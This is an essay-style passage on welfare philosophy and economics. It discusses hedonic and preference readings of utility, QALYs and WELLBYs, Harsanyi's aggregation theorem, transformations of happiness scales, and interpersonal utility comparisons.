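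A hedonist could still defend the longer procedure. Remembering a horrible colonoscopy is unpleasant, and the memory may lead a patient to avoid later screening that would catch a cancer early. Both harms count towards the total for her life and could easily outweigh an extra minute or two of mild discomfort. So even if she misremembers how bad the procedure was, choosing the one she will remember as less unpleasant may not reduce her pleasure overall.

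It is harder to say this about cold water. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked people to hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, people held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. The water was still unpleasant, and people took their hands out as soon as they could. The experimenter then told them to choose one of the two trials to repeat. Of the 32 people in the main experiment, 69% chose the longer trial, as did 65% of 37 people in a replication. In the main experiment, 17 of the 21 people whose pain clearly fell as the water warmed chose the longer trial, compared with only five of the other 11.

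Anyone who repeats the longer trial gets all the pain of the shorter one and then another 30 seconds of milder pain. That is plainly worse on the hedonic reading, but better on the simplest preference reading, because most participants chose it. However, Kahneman and colleagues also report that when people compare descriptions of two such trials side by side, almost all of them pick the shorter one. A philosopher who counts only informed preferences can therefore agree with the hedonist that most participants chose badly. The results are good evidence that choices don't always maximise pleasure, but they give no reason to think that the hedonic and informed-preference readings recommend different choices.

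The evidence also comes from a narrow range of situations. Kahneman and his co-authors point out that the episodes were short, that people had nothing to do during them, and that none mixed pleasure with pain. Results from episodes such as colonoscopies are therefore a poor basis for conclusions about choices such as which career to pursue.

### Choosing to be less happy

Stronger evidence of a disagreement would come from people who choose an option they expect to make them less happy. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, looked for such people among 2,699 respondents: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a national sample of American adults, and students at Cornell. One question described two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed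 about six. Respondents were asked which job they thought they would choose, and which they thought would give them a happier life.

Across all the scenarios, the two answers matched 83% of the time. When they differed, they usually differed in the same direction. In Denver, 12% of people thought the job with more sleep would make them happier but would take the better-paid one, and 1% said the reverse. Among the students who expected one job to make them happier than the other, the figures were 23% and 1%. In all seven scenarios that set more money against something else, such as a shorter commute or living near friends, more people chose the money than expected it to make them happier.

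The largest gap came when students had to choose between following a passion and a more practical career. Of those who expected a difference in happiness, 35% thought they would be happier following their passion but would choose the practical career. Benjamin and colleagues also included a choice between an apple and an orange as a check on their method, since someone choosing between them has little to consider besides enjoyment. Only 5% of answers to that question showed a conflict between choice and expected happiness.

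The 83% isn't a reliable estimate of how often happiness and choice agree in everyday life, because the researchers picked some of their scenarios expecting a conflict, and people make most daily choices without much deliberation. But agreement was lowest in the scenarios modelled on decisions that students had described as important. If that pattern holds more widely, the two readings usually recommend the same option in minor choices, such as what to have for lunch, but differ more often in important ones, such as which job to take.

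Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other aspects of their lives. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41%. Without happiness, those eleven accounted for 21%. But four of them mattered even when a student expected the options to make her equally happy. A sense of purpose mattered most, followed by control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status.

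Some of these choices may not show a disagreement about the chooser's own utility. Someone who accepts a duller life for the sake of her family may be making a sacrifice, and a theorist such as Overvold, who counts only desires for a part in one's own life, would not say that she is better off for it. Choices made for purpose or control are harder to explain as sacrifices, because people want these things in their own lives. They are also the kind of thing a list theorist would include.

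A hedonist will say that these people are making a mistake. A theory from the psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues would support her. They think that people making choices give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things they can count, such as a salary. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that these choices aren't mistakes and that scientists have misread what people want. The surveys can't settle this, but they do show that many people would choose the money for some reason other than expecting it to make them happier.

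The surveys have two weaknesses. Nobody took either job, so both the choices and the happiness were hypothetical. Also, people who are asked two similar questions may assume they should give different answers. When the researchers asked each person only one of the questions, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it fell by about a third, from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

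The difference between the readings affects the prices economists put on things people can't buy. Suppose living on a quiet street adds 0.2 points to someone's reported happiness, and an extra £1,000 a year adds 0.1. An economist who goes by happiness will value the quiet at £2,000 a year. But if money, relative to quiet, has twice as much weight in her choices as in her happiness, she would pay only £1,000 a year for it. Benjamin and colleagues think that, under some conditions, the happiness method will systematically give higher values than people's choices do, because it understates how much they care about money.

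### Valuing a year of illness

Whenever health economists value an illness, they have to decide whether to base the value on people's choices or on their experience. They often measure the benefits of treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. They can describe someone's health with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Each question has three possible answers, so the questionnaire distinguishes 243 states of health.

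One way to value these states is the time trade-off. People imagine living in a state for ten years and then dying, and say how many years in full health would be just as good. In an example from slides published by the Paul-Martini-Stiftung, a German foundation, someone answers 8.5 years for trouble walking, which gives that state a value of 0.85. Curing her for those ten years would then gain 1.5 QALYs.

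These values are decision utilities, and in Britain and most other places they come from the general public rather than patients. Kahneman thinks a healthy person who values blindness this way is really reporting how afraid she is of going blind. Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, argue more generally that we are unlikely to learn much from decision utility about what it is like to live with an illness.

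Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and their colleagues compared people living with a colostomy, people who had had theirs reversed, and people who had never had one. Kahneman reports that the three groups were in much the same mood, yet the former patients remembered the colostomy as hell. In a time trade-off, former patients put the loss from having a colostomy at twice what current patients did. If current patients put it at 0.15 QALYs a year, former patients would put it at 0.30. Sparing someone ten years with a colostomy would then gain 1.5 QALYs by current patients' figure, 3 by former patients' figure, and almost nothing if judged by patients' moods.

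Kahneman explains the discrepancy by what people attend to. Someone who has just become paraplegic thinks of little else, but within a month paraplegics are in a reasonably good mood more than half the time, because they are enjoying a meal or talking to friends. People who are asked about paraplegia think only about the paraplegia, so they exaggerate how much it matters. Kahneman calls this the focusing illusion. He found the same effect when he asked about California. Most Americans expect Californians to be happier because of the climate, but by his measures they aren't.

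Kahneman names chronic pain, depression and loud noise as conditions people don't get used to, since they keep drawing attention. A health service that went by patients' experience rather than the public's preferences would therefore spend its money differently. In a hypothetical example, it can treat either 100 people who have trouble walking or 100 people with depression, for a year. If the losses are 0.15 and 0.10, based on the public's preferences, treating the first group gains 15 QALYs and treating the second gains 10. If they are 0.05 and 0.20, based on patients' experience, the gains are 5 and 20. In valuation data from the Office of Health Economics (2011), a British research organisation, mental health also has more weight in people's happiness than in their stated preferences.

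A preference theorist can object to the health service going by experience, because ignorance doesn't explain all of the gap. Current colostomy patients know what a colostomy is like and are in a normal mood, yet they would still give up some of their remaining life to be rid of it. Dolan notes in *Thinking about it* that people will often sacrifice a lot of life expectancy to relieve conditions to which patients seem largely to adapt. Kahneman answers that asking patients about this trade creates a focusing illusion in them too, by reminding them of something they mostly forget. That may explain some of their willingness, but people might also reasonably want a working body for more than the pleasure it brings, just as the students wanted control over their lives. If they do, the choice of treatment really does depend on whether the health service goes by informed preference or by mood.

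Kahneman later partly accepted this objection. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, explored basing economic appraisal on experience. They considered measuring it with the day reconstruction method, in which people divide a day into episodes and say how they felt in each. Two years later, in the lecture that became *QALYs versus Experience*, Kahneman said that he could no longer defend experience as the only measure of well-being and now thought that life satisfaction mattered too. The correlation between experience and life satisfaction is about .4, or perhaps .6 after correcting for measurement error, so a policy could easily improve one and do little for the other.

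### Bednets or therapy

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Unlike a QALY, it can cover benefits unrelated to health. Life satisfaction doesn't fit neatly into any of the three readings. Kahneman treats it as a kind of remembered utility, because people have to look back and judge. It also seems closer to preference than happiness is. In the Denver surveys of Benjamin and colleagues, people's choices conflicted with their expected life satisfaction 11% of the time and with their expected happiness 17%.

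The Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities mainly by their effects on life satisfaction, has compared giving out malaria bednets with group therapy for depression. Bednets mostly save the lives of young children, while therapy improves existing lives. Most of the disagreement over which is better can arise even among people who share a single reading of utility.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the same money could save one child or treat 100 depressed women. Therapy raises each woman's life satisfaction by one point for two years, which comes to 200 WELLBYs. The child, if saved, will live another 60 years with a life satisfaction of 4.5. The value of those years depends on the neutral point, the score at which a year of life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If the neutral point is *n*, saving the child is worth 60 × (4.5 − *n*) WELLBYs.

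| What we assume | Saving the child | Therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral point of 0; every lost year counts in full | 270 | 200 |
| Neutral point of 2; every lost year counts in full | 150 | 200 |
| Neutral point of 0; the child's lost years count for half | 135 | 200 |
| As in the first row, but measuring mood, which therapy raises by 1.5 points | 270 | 300 |

The second row changes only the neutral point, and therapy then scores higher. The third row changes only how bad we assume it is to die young. Some philosophers think death is a smaller loss for a baby than for a young adult, because the baby has so little psychological connection to the person he would have become. Followers of Epicurus think death isn't bad at all for the one who dies, so saving the child counts only for the sickness and grief it prevents. A hedonist and a preference theorist could each take either side, so the disagreement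 would remain even if everybody agreed about what utility is.

Only the last row changes what we count as utility. There we assume that therapy improves the women's moods more than their life satisfaction, and that the child's mood would also average 4.5. Therapy then ranks higher without any change in the neutral point or the badness of death.

People can also disagree about the facts. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends bednets, replied that the institute had overestimated the benefits of therapy. In the invented example, halving those benefits would put bednets ahead in every row.

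However, the neutral point depends partly on the reading. Kahneman and colleagues think that people can recognise a hedonically neutral moment, just as they can tell when water feels neither hot nor cold. If they are right, a hedonist has a natural place to put zero. The time trade-off puts zero elsewhere, at a state in which people would give up all their time for no extra time in full health. Life satisfaction has no such marker. A woman who scores her life at 2 out of 10 may be badly disappointed with it and still find it well worth living. So choosing a different reading can also move the neutral point, and in the example that is enough to reverse the ranking, even if the therapy's benefit is the same on every reading.

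## Whether utility comes in amounts that can be summed

In the bednets example, we counted a point of life satisfaction as the same amount wherever it fell on the scale. A total makes no sense otherwise. But a score of 6 might show only that someone is more satisfied than she was at 5, without showing by how much.

If all we know is how each person ranks the options, we can't add up their utilities. Suppose a government must choose between two policies, X and Y. X is better for Ann and Y is better for Bob. We record this by giving X a 5 for each of them and Y a 2 for Ann and a 7 for Bob. Squaring the numbers preserves both rankings but changes which policy has the larger total.

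| Numbers used | Policy X | Policy Y | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 7 = 9 | X |
| Squared | 25 + 25 = 50 | 4 + 49 = 53 | Y |
| Doubled, plus 3 | 13 + 13 = 26 | 7 + 17 = 24 | X |

On the original numbers, Ann loses 3 if the government picks Y and Bob gains 2, so X has the larger total. After squaring, she loses 21 and he gains 24, so Y does. If utility is only ordinal, neither set of numbers is more accurate than the other, so there is no fact about which policy has the larger total. Doubling each number and adding 3, as in the last row, doesn't change which total is larger, because it doubles every difference.

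On a cardinal scale, we can change only the unit and the zero point. Temperature is the usual example. A rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 20°C, whether we measure it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Greaves quotes John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 remark that temperature was originally an ordinal quantity and became cardinal as the science of heat developed. They thought something similar was happening to utility.

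### Amounts from gambles

Their own contribution was a way to get a cardinal scale from a ranking, provided the ranking includes lotteries. Suppose Ann prefers going to a concert to seeing a film, and prefers seeing a film to staying at home. We give the concert 1 and staying at home 0. To place the film, we look for a gamble between the concert and home that she finds exactly as good as the film. If she is indifferent when the chance of the concert is 60%, the film gets 0.6.

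These numbers are her von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utilities. Of any two lotteries, she prefers the one with the higher expected value, which is the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. If we squared the numbers, the film would drop to 0.36 while the gamble stayed at 0.6, so the gamble would rank above the film, although Ann doesn't prefer it. Only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, so we could also use 0, 60 and 100, or 32, 92 and 132. On all of these scales, the step from home to the film is one and a half times the step from the film to the concert.

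The method works only if Ann's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. She must be able to compare any two lotteries, which is a lot to ask, and her comparisons must be consistent. There must be some odds at which she is indifferent between the film and the gamble. And if she swaps one prize in a lottery for a prize she likes better, she must prefer the new lottery, whatever the other prizes are.

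Broome notes that this suits people who hold the preference reading, because it gives them a measure of how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, which they can calculate from her preferences alone. He thinks being able to observe preferences has no bearing on whether VNM utility measures well-being, which remains controversial.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi used VNM utility to argue for the utilitarian sum. His aggregation theorem, published in 1955, concerns several rankings of the same lotteries. There is one for each person, and one for how good the lotteries are overall. Harsanyi took the personal rankings to be preferences, while Greaves takes them to show what is better for each person. With a fixed population, she states three conditions:

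1. The overall ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Each person's ranking obeys them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

The conclusion is that the overall ranking follows a sum of individual VNM utilities. We can choose a utility function for each person so that one lottery is better than another exactly when it has the higher value of

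*V* = E[*u*₁] + E[*u*₂] + E[*u*₃] + …

where E[*u*₁] is the first person's expected utility in the lottery, and so on. The choice of functions determines how much each person counts relative to the others, and the theorem doesn't settle that.

The two societies from the square-root example show why other rules fail. The square-root rule scored one at 10 (one person at 100, the other at 0) and the other at 12 (both at 36). If the people's numbers are VNM utilities and a coin toss decides which of the two gets the 100, each has an expected utility of 50. The toss is then better for both than a certain 36, so by the third condition it is better overall. But the square-root rule scores the result at 10 whichever way the coin lands, so by the first condition the toss must also score 10, which is less than 12. Anyone who adds square roots of VNM utilities therefore has to give up one of the conditions.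 The plain sum gives the toss 100 and the equal society 72, so it ranks the toss higher, as the third condition requires.

The general argument is similar. Two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utility must be equally good overall, by the third condition, so overall value depends only on people's expected utilities. If we toss a coin between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two lotteries would have given her. The overall ranking obeys the same axioms, so overall value must be halfway too, and the same holds for any other odds. Only a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant, always behaves like this. The weights must be positive because making one person better off and nobody worse off is an improvement. We can absorb the weights into the units of each person's utility.

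People who reject the conclusion have usually doubted the first or third condition. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself can say the toss is worse than it looks, because one person is bound to end up with nothing. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the first condition in 1967. Suppose two people could each benefit equally from something that can't be divided. Expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to one of them, but tossing the coin seems fairer.

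Harsanyi had published another argument in 1953, which Broome also describes. In it, someone chooses a society to live in without knowing which position she will have, though she has an equal chance of each. If she is rational, she picks the society with the highest expected utility for her. Harsanyi assumed that utility measures well-being, so she picks the society with the highest average well-being. All the societies have the same population, so this society also has the highest total well-being.

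### Does VNM utility measure well-being?

Both arguments depend on that assumption, which the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark rejected. They accepted that Harsanyi might have shown that overall good is a sum of VNM utilities. But utilitarians want to add up well-being, they argued, and Harsanyi had given no reason to think that differences in VNM utility correspond in size to differences in well-being.

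Suppose Ann's well-being would be 0, 36 or 100 in three outcomes. She finds a certain 36 exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 0. The gamble offers 60 units of well-being on average, so she is being cautious. With a suitable choice of unit, her VNM utilities are 0, 6 and 10, the square roots of her well-being. If everyone is like Ann, adding up VNM utilities means adding up the square roots of well-being, which gives extra weight to the badly off. Harsanyi's theorem would then support that rule rather than the plain sum of well-being.

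Sen and Harsanyi argued about this in print but made little progress. Sen said that VNM values obviously matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but that nobody is obliged to talk about them whenever she talks about welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted us to act as good utilitarians but use words that disguise the fact, which he called a "camouflage operation". In a dialogue by Sen, one speaker asks what welfare numbers could mean if they aren't VNM numbers. The other answers that they reflect his own views, reached by introspection, about how well off people are and how large the gaps between them are.

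Greaves thinks that Harsanyi did fail to grasp Sen's point, but that he was right not to, because the point had no definite content. She asks what utilitarians before the 1940s meant by "well-being". If they meant a quantity that matches VNM utility on the sizes of differences, then Harsanyi proved their claim, except for how much each person counts. If they meant a quantity on some other scale, such as the one that gives Ann 0, 36 and 100, he proved them wrong. Sen and Weymark worried that the second possibility might be true. But both possibilities assume that "well-being" referred to a single scale, and Greaves suspects that it didn't.

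If Greaves is right, Harsanyi made "utility" more precise, as a physics textbook writer makes "mass" more precise by announcing that it will mean rest mass. This did not change the subject, because whatever was true on all the word's admissible meanings is still true. The utilitarian claim had been too indefinite to be true or false, and he gave it a meaning on which he could prove it. Greaves criticises him only for not explaining that he was doing this.

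Greaves bases this on a theory of how words get their meanings. A good interpretation makes most of what people say true, or at least reasonable, and it matches their words to fairly natural quantities rather than contrived ones. The first consideration favours the VNM scale, which comes from judgements about which gambles are better, so its differences reflect how much is at stake. The second might favour a scale based on the physical workings of the brain, if there is one. Greaves can't say which consideration is stronger, so her conclusion is tentative.

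People also say things about well-being that presuppose it comes in amounts. Greaves mentions the platitude that a hundred dollars would benefit someone more if she were on the breadline than if she were comfortably off. She also quotes Broome, who doubts that we have a clear intuitive concept of *how much* better one thing is than another. If we had no such concept at all, "well-being" would be a purely ordinal term, and Harsanyi would have been revising its meaning.

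But platitudes like this don't single out a scale. Suppose Ann's VNM utility is the square root of her wealth in dollars. An extra $100 takes her utility from 10 to about 14 if she starts with $100, and from 100 to about 100.5 if she starts with $10,000. Squaring these utilities gives her wealth again, and the platitude rules out that scale because $100 would add the same amount however rich she is. But if we take the square root of the utilities instead, $100 still adds more when she is poor. The platitude fits both this scale and the VNM scale, yet totals on the two can rank outcomes differently.

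### Three other scales

We can always produce a rival scale by stretching VNM utility, as in these examples. But Sen and Weymark's case would be stronger if some other method led to a cardinal scale without starting from gambles. Greaves knows of only three attempts, and thinks only one has been defended in print.

One method is to count the steps between levels of happiness. If hedonism is true, we can group together all the brain states in which a person is equally happy and put the groups in order. The difference between two levels is the number of steps from one to the other. If there are four levels between being bored and being content, being content is five steps above being bored. Edgeworth explored a version of this method in 1881.

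Counting the steps between two levels of happiness makes sense only if we can rank any two levels and there are finitely many between them. If happiness varies continuously, the number of levels in between is infinite. Even a finite count might not measure anything important. There might be fifty distinguishable levels of mild contentment and only five of agony, but it would be odd to conclude that relieving the worst agony matters less than making a contented person slightly more contented.

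A second method also assumes hedonism, and measures well-being by a physical quantity that underlies happiness, such as the firing rate of certain neurons or the concentration of a hormone. Greaves regards it as unsettled whether any such quantity exists. If one does, we would still have to choose a scale for it. Chemists measure acidity by the logarithm of a concentration, and a neuroscientist who did the same for happiness would get different ratios between differences in well-being than one who used the concentration itself. Nothing about the hormone would show which scale measures how much the person benefits.

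A third method doesn't need hedonism. Suppose a life can go better or worse in several respects, such as health, education and housing. If moving Ann from a small house to a medium one would exactly make up for a certain decline in her health, and so would moving her from a medium house to a large one, then the two moves are equally large improvements. With enough comparisons like this, we can construct a scale for each respect and add up the scores to get the value of her life.

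This requires separability, which means that what counts as an improvement in one respect doesn't depend on the others. Often it does. A house with a garden is worth more to Ann if she is well enough to use the garden, and Greaves doesn't find separability plausible for respects like these. Someone who holds a hybrid view has to reject it for knowledge and enjoyment, because he thinks each is worth much more with the other than without it.

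Kahneman and his co-authors applied the same kind of condition to moments when they wrote total utility as an integral over time. If ten minutes of one pain are as bad as five minutes of another, the second pain is twice as bad per minute. This gives a scale for pain without any gambles, as long as the badness of each moment doesn't depend on what came before or after. The scale needn't agree with VNM utility, because a patient could accept that trade between durations and still take risks as though a minute of the second pain were three times as bad as a minute of the first. A hedonist would have to choose between the two scales, and the ranking of pains from mild to severe wouldn't help her.

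### When the rankings disagree

So far we have assumed, as Greaves does, that everyone agrees on which outcomes are better for Ann, and have only asked how to put numbers on them. But the three readings sometimes disagree about which outcomes are better. Some students, as we saw, chose the better-paid job although they expected to be happier in the one with more sleep. For such a student, the better-paid job is better on the preference reading, at least if we go by what she would choose, and worse on the hedonic reading.

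Stretching a scale never changes the order of the things on it, so no choice of scale can remove this disagreement. Harsanyi's stipulation can't remove it either, because VNM utilities have to come from a ranking, and here there are two. A policy that moved all these students into better-paid jobs and affected nobody else would make each of them better off on the preference reading and worse off on the hedonic one. By Harsanyi's third condition, the policy would then be an improvement on the first reading and a change for the worse on the second, even before any utilities are summed.

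Harsanyi had an answer because he worked with preferences throughout, but this approach assumes the preference reading of utility, which a hedonist rejects.

She also has less use for VNM utility. Suppose she wants to know whether the film is better for Ann than a gamble between the concert and staying at home. If she compares how much pleasure each offers on average, she must already know how much pleasure each evening contains, and the VNM numbers will only reproduce those amounts. If she uses Ann's attitude to risk instead, how much each pleasure counts will depend on Ann's preferences. List theorists face the same choice when they ask whether a secure friendship is better for someone than a gamble between a closer one and loneliness. Greaves's reply to Sen and Weymark is therefore most convincing on the preference reading. It may work on the others, but only after we have settled how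 to rank gambles on those readings.

### Stretching a happiness scale

Researchers who compare the average happiness of groups also need a cardinal scale, because an average is a sum divided by the number of people. Bond and Lang (2016) argued in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that surveys almost never supply one. Their example was two groups who are asked how happy they are.

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
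|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier. Bond and Lang treat happiness as continuous, with each answer covering a range of it, and first make the common assumption that it is normally distributed in each group. If the boundaries between the answers are at 0 and 1, average happiness is 0.50 in group A and 0.60 in group B. But happiness also varies more in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.68, compared with 0.59 in group A. On these estimates, people below about the 13th percentile in group B are less happy than people at the same percentile in group A.

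If happiness is ordinal, we may stretch the bottom of the scale as much as we like, provided we keep everyone in the same order. Bond and Lang do this by replacing each level of happiness *x* with −e^(−*cx*), where a larger *c* means more stretching. A group with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* then has an average of

−exp(−*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2)

As *c* grows, the term with the standard deviation dominates, and the group with more variation falls behind. Here, A overtakes B once *c* is above about 1.8. Bond and Lang consider values up to 2 plausible, since happiness would then be no more skewed than income. When the group with the lower average has more variation, stretching the top of the scale reverses the ranking instead. Bond and Lang prove that a reversal of one kind or the other is always possible if the two distributions have the same standard shape but different spreads, and in large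 samples the estimated spreads are almost never equal.

The effects on published findings are large. Assuming normal distributions, Bond and Lang ranked 57 countries by average happiness, and Ghana came fourth. It came first when they stretched the top of the scale with *c* = 2, and 55th when they stretched the bottom by the same amount. They also estimated that a one-point rise in unemployment reduces happiness 1.91 times as much as a one-point rise in inflation. This figure rose to about three when they stretched the bottom, and unemployment had almost no effect when they stretched the top. The advice to a government choosing between unemployment and inflation would therefore depend on which scale was used. The finding that married people are happier than people who have never married was the only one they examined that survived every stretch they thought plausible. In the final version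 of their paper, published in 2019, they reported that the data from nine prominent areas of happiness research failed to meet the conditions for ranking groups without assuming a particular shape.

Stretching the bottom of the scale has the same effect on a total as leaving the scale alone and giving extra weight to unhappy people. Someone who judges that things are better in group A might think that A is happier, or she might think that B is happier but that its unhappiest members matter more. The survey answers are compatible with both views, just as Ann's gambles didn't show whether she was cautious or got less out of the best outcome.

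### How people use the scale

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, replied with a test. If one group has a smaller share of its members at or below every point on the scale, no numbering that keeps the answers in order can give it the lower average. Group B meets this condition, because 19% of its members are "not too happy", against 20% in A, and 72% are "pretty happy" or worse, against 80%. B therefore has the higher average whether we score the three answers 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 1 and 100, or 0, 99 and 100.

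So Bond and Lang can rank A above B only by assuming that the people in B who said "not too happy" were, on average, much unhappier than the people in A who said the same. Kaiser and Vendrik regard such reversals as speculative. Many other findings fail the test, but Kaiser and Vendrik argue that these could be reversed only if people used the scale in a strongly non-linear way, and that the evidence suggests people use it roughly linearly.

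That evidence was thin until Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, began to collect more, which they extended in 2026. They measure how unevenly someone spaces the points on a scale by

*C* = (standard deviation of the gaps between points) / (largest possible standard deviation)

*C* is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. In April 2026 they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to arrange sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the scores to be. The sliders started in random positions so that their placement wouldn't suggest an answer. Among people who passed the checks on attention and understanding, *C* averaged 0.174 after adjustments, and about 36% said they had meant the gaps to be equal.

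Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. If any stretching is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so that something that seemed to raise satisfaction seems to lower it. With *C* between 0.15 and 0.20, the figure is about 25%. Most of these estimates are for minor control variables. Of the results that the papers discuss and that were statistically significant at the 5% level, almost none can change sign under such mild stretching. Kaiser and Lepinteur also tested the assumption behind Bond and Lang's example by measuring life satisfaction both in categories and on a continuous scale. The two measures gave nearly identical results.

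Bond and Lang could accept all this and still object, because they say their argument would hold even if surveys measured happiness perfectly, as long as happiness itself is ordinal. The sliders suggest that people think of satisfaction as having amounts, as does the platitude about a hundred dollars. But a person can space her sliders evenly without there being a fact about which amounts are equal, just as she might say that one package is twice as big as another. Kaiser and Lepinteur also asked people to rate their height from 0 to 10 and then report their actual height. The ratings were fairly close to linear, with a *C* of about 0.14, but no one has an equivalent of centimetres to compare satisfaction ratings with.

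Even if we accept the slider results, they support conclusions about direction much better than conclusions about size. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the signs for income and unemployment are fairly robust, but that estimates of how much income would make up for being unemployed can vary substantially under plausible stretching of the scale, and utilitarians need the sizes. Suppose one programme raises 100 people from 3 to 4 on the scale, and another raises 90 people from 7 to 8. If all the gaps are equal, the first programme does more good, by 100 to 90. If the gap between 7 and 8 is a fifth larger than the others, the second does more, by 108 to 100. That uneven scale has a *C* of about 0.02, which is still far closer to even spacing than the average person's scale.

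## Comparing one person's utility with another's

When we compared those two programmes, we also assumed that a point of satisfaction is worth as much to one person as to another. Having a cardinal scale for each person doesn't justify that assumption. Suppose policy X gives Ann and Bob 5 each, while policy Y gives Ann 2 and Bob 7. X has the larger total, by 10 to 9. But a cardinal scale allows us to double Bob's numbers and leave Ann's alone. X then totals 15 and Y totals 16, so the ranking reverses even though nothing about either person has changed.

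To add up their utilities, we need an exchange rate. If one unit on Bob's original scale is worth *k* units on Ann's, then X totals 5 + 5*k* and Y totals 2 + 7*k*, so Y is ahead whenever *k* is above 1.5. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, call a judgement of this kind a unit comparison. In their example, Donald gives $5 to a charity that distributes bednets, and loses far less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain. They think some such judgements are obviously true. They also discuss level comparisons, such as the judgement that they themselves are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome. A utilitarian with a fixed population needs only unit comparisons, because adding 3 to all of Bob's numbers raises both totals by 3. Someone who wants to help the worse off first has to compare levels to identify them.

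Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the exchange rate between one person's utility and another's. Greaves points out that if well-being has a common unit, the plain sum of well-being and a weighted sum that counts Ann's well-being ten times are different theories. Both satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, so Harsanyi proved at most that some weighted sum is correct. If well-being has no common unit, the plain sum is undefined. Later theorists added an axiom of anonymity, under which swapping two people's levels of well-being makes no difference overall. That excludes the extra weight for Ann, but we can apply the axiom only if we already know which of Bob's levels matches which of hers.

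### What Robbins denied

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that observation can't tell us how one person's utility compares with another's. He imagined two people who disagree about which of them gets more satisfaction from their own income. Asking them doesn't help, because each may sincerely claim to get more. A blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction. Introspection can't settle the question either, since neither person can look into the other's mind.

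Robbins concluded that economists have no scientific basis for saying that a pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. In a comment first published in 1938, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins 1997), he nevertheless called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender" and was willing to assume, when judging policies, that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. He recalled a story about a Brahmin who told a British official that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he didn't think he could refute him as one could refute a mistake about prices.

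Many readers took Robbins to have said more than he did. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, reports that most economists follow him in thinking interpersonal comparisons of utility impossible, or at least unscientific. Austrian school economists wanted to ban these comparisons from welfare economics, but Mises Wire, a publication sympathetic to that school, points out that Robbins never called them meaningless. The Austrian economist Murray Rothbard criticised him for this in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*. Rothbard asked in what units two people's capacities for satisfaction are supposed to be equal if there is no unit of satisfaction.

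That is a good question for anyone who thinks there is no unit, but Robbins's argument shows only that we can't observe one. The exchange rate between Ann and Bob might be definite but impossible to discover, like the number of Caesar's hairs. In that case, "equal capacity" is a guess that could be right or wrong. If there is no exchange rate, "equal capacity" is a convention. Which is true depends on what utility is.

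### Comparing feelings

The hedonic reading offers the best hope of a common unit. If Ann's headache and Bob's toothache are both feelings with some intensity, one may be twice as intense as the other, whether or not anyone can tell. Broome says that Bentham seems to have assumed that pleasures and pains are comparable between people, and that most modern authors find this implausible. Bentham had doubts too, at least about adding them. Binmore (2009), in an article also called *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes his remark that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Bentham's worry was that one man's happiness never becomes another's. But a greengrocer can add the weights of apples and pears without turning one into the other. The difficulty is finding a similar common measure for happiness.

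One way to compare people's utility is Edgeworth's method, which counts the smallest noticeable steps between levels of happiness and gives each step equal weight, whoever experiences it. Suppose Ann can distinguish twenty levels of pain between feeling fine and having a migraine, and Bob can distinguish ten. By Edgeworth's rule, curing her migraine does twice as much good as curing his. That might be right if her migraines are worse. But she might just be better at telling similar pains apart, as a piano tuner is better than most people at telling similar notes apart but doesn't hear them any louder.

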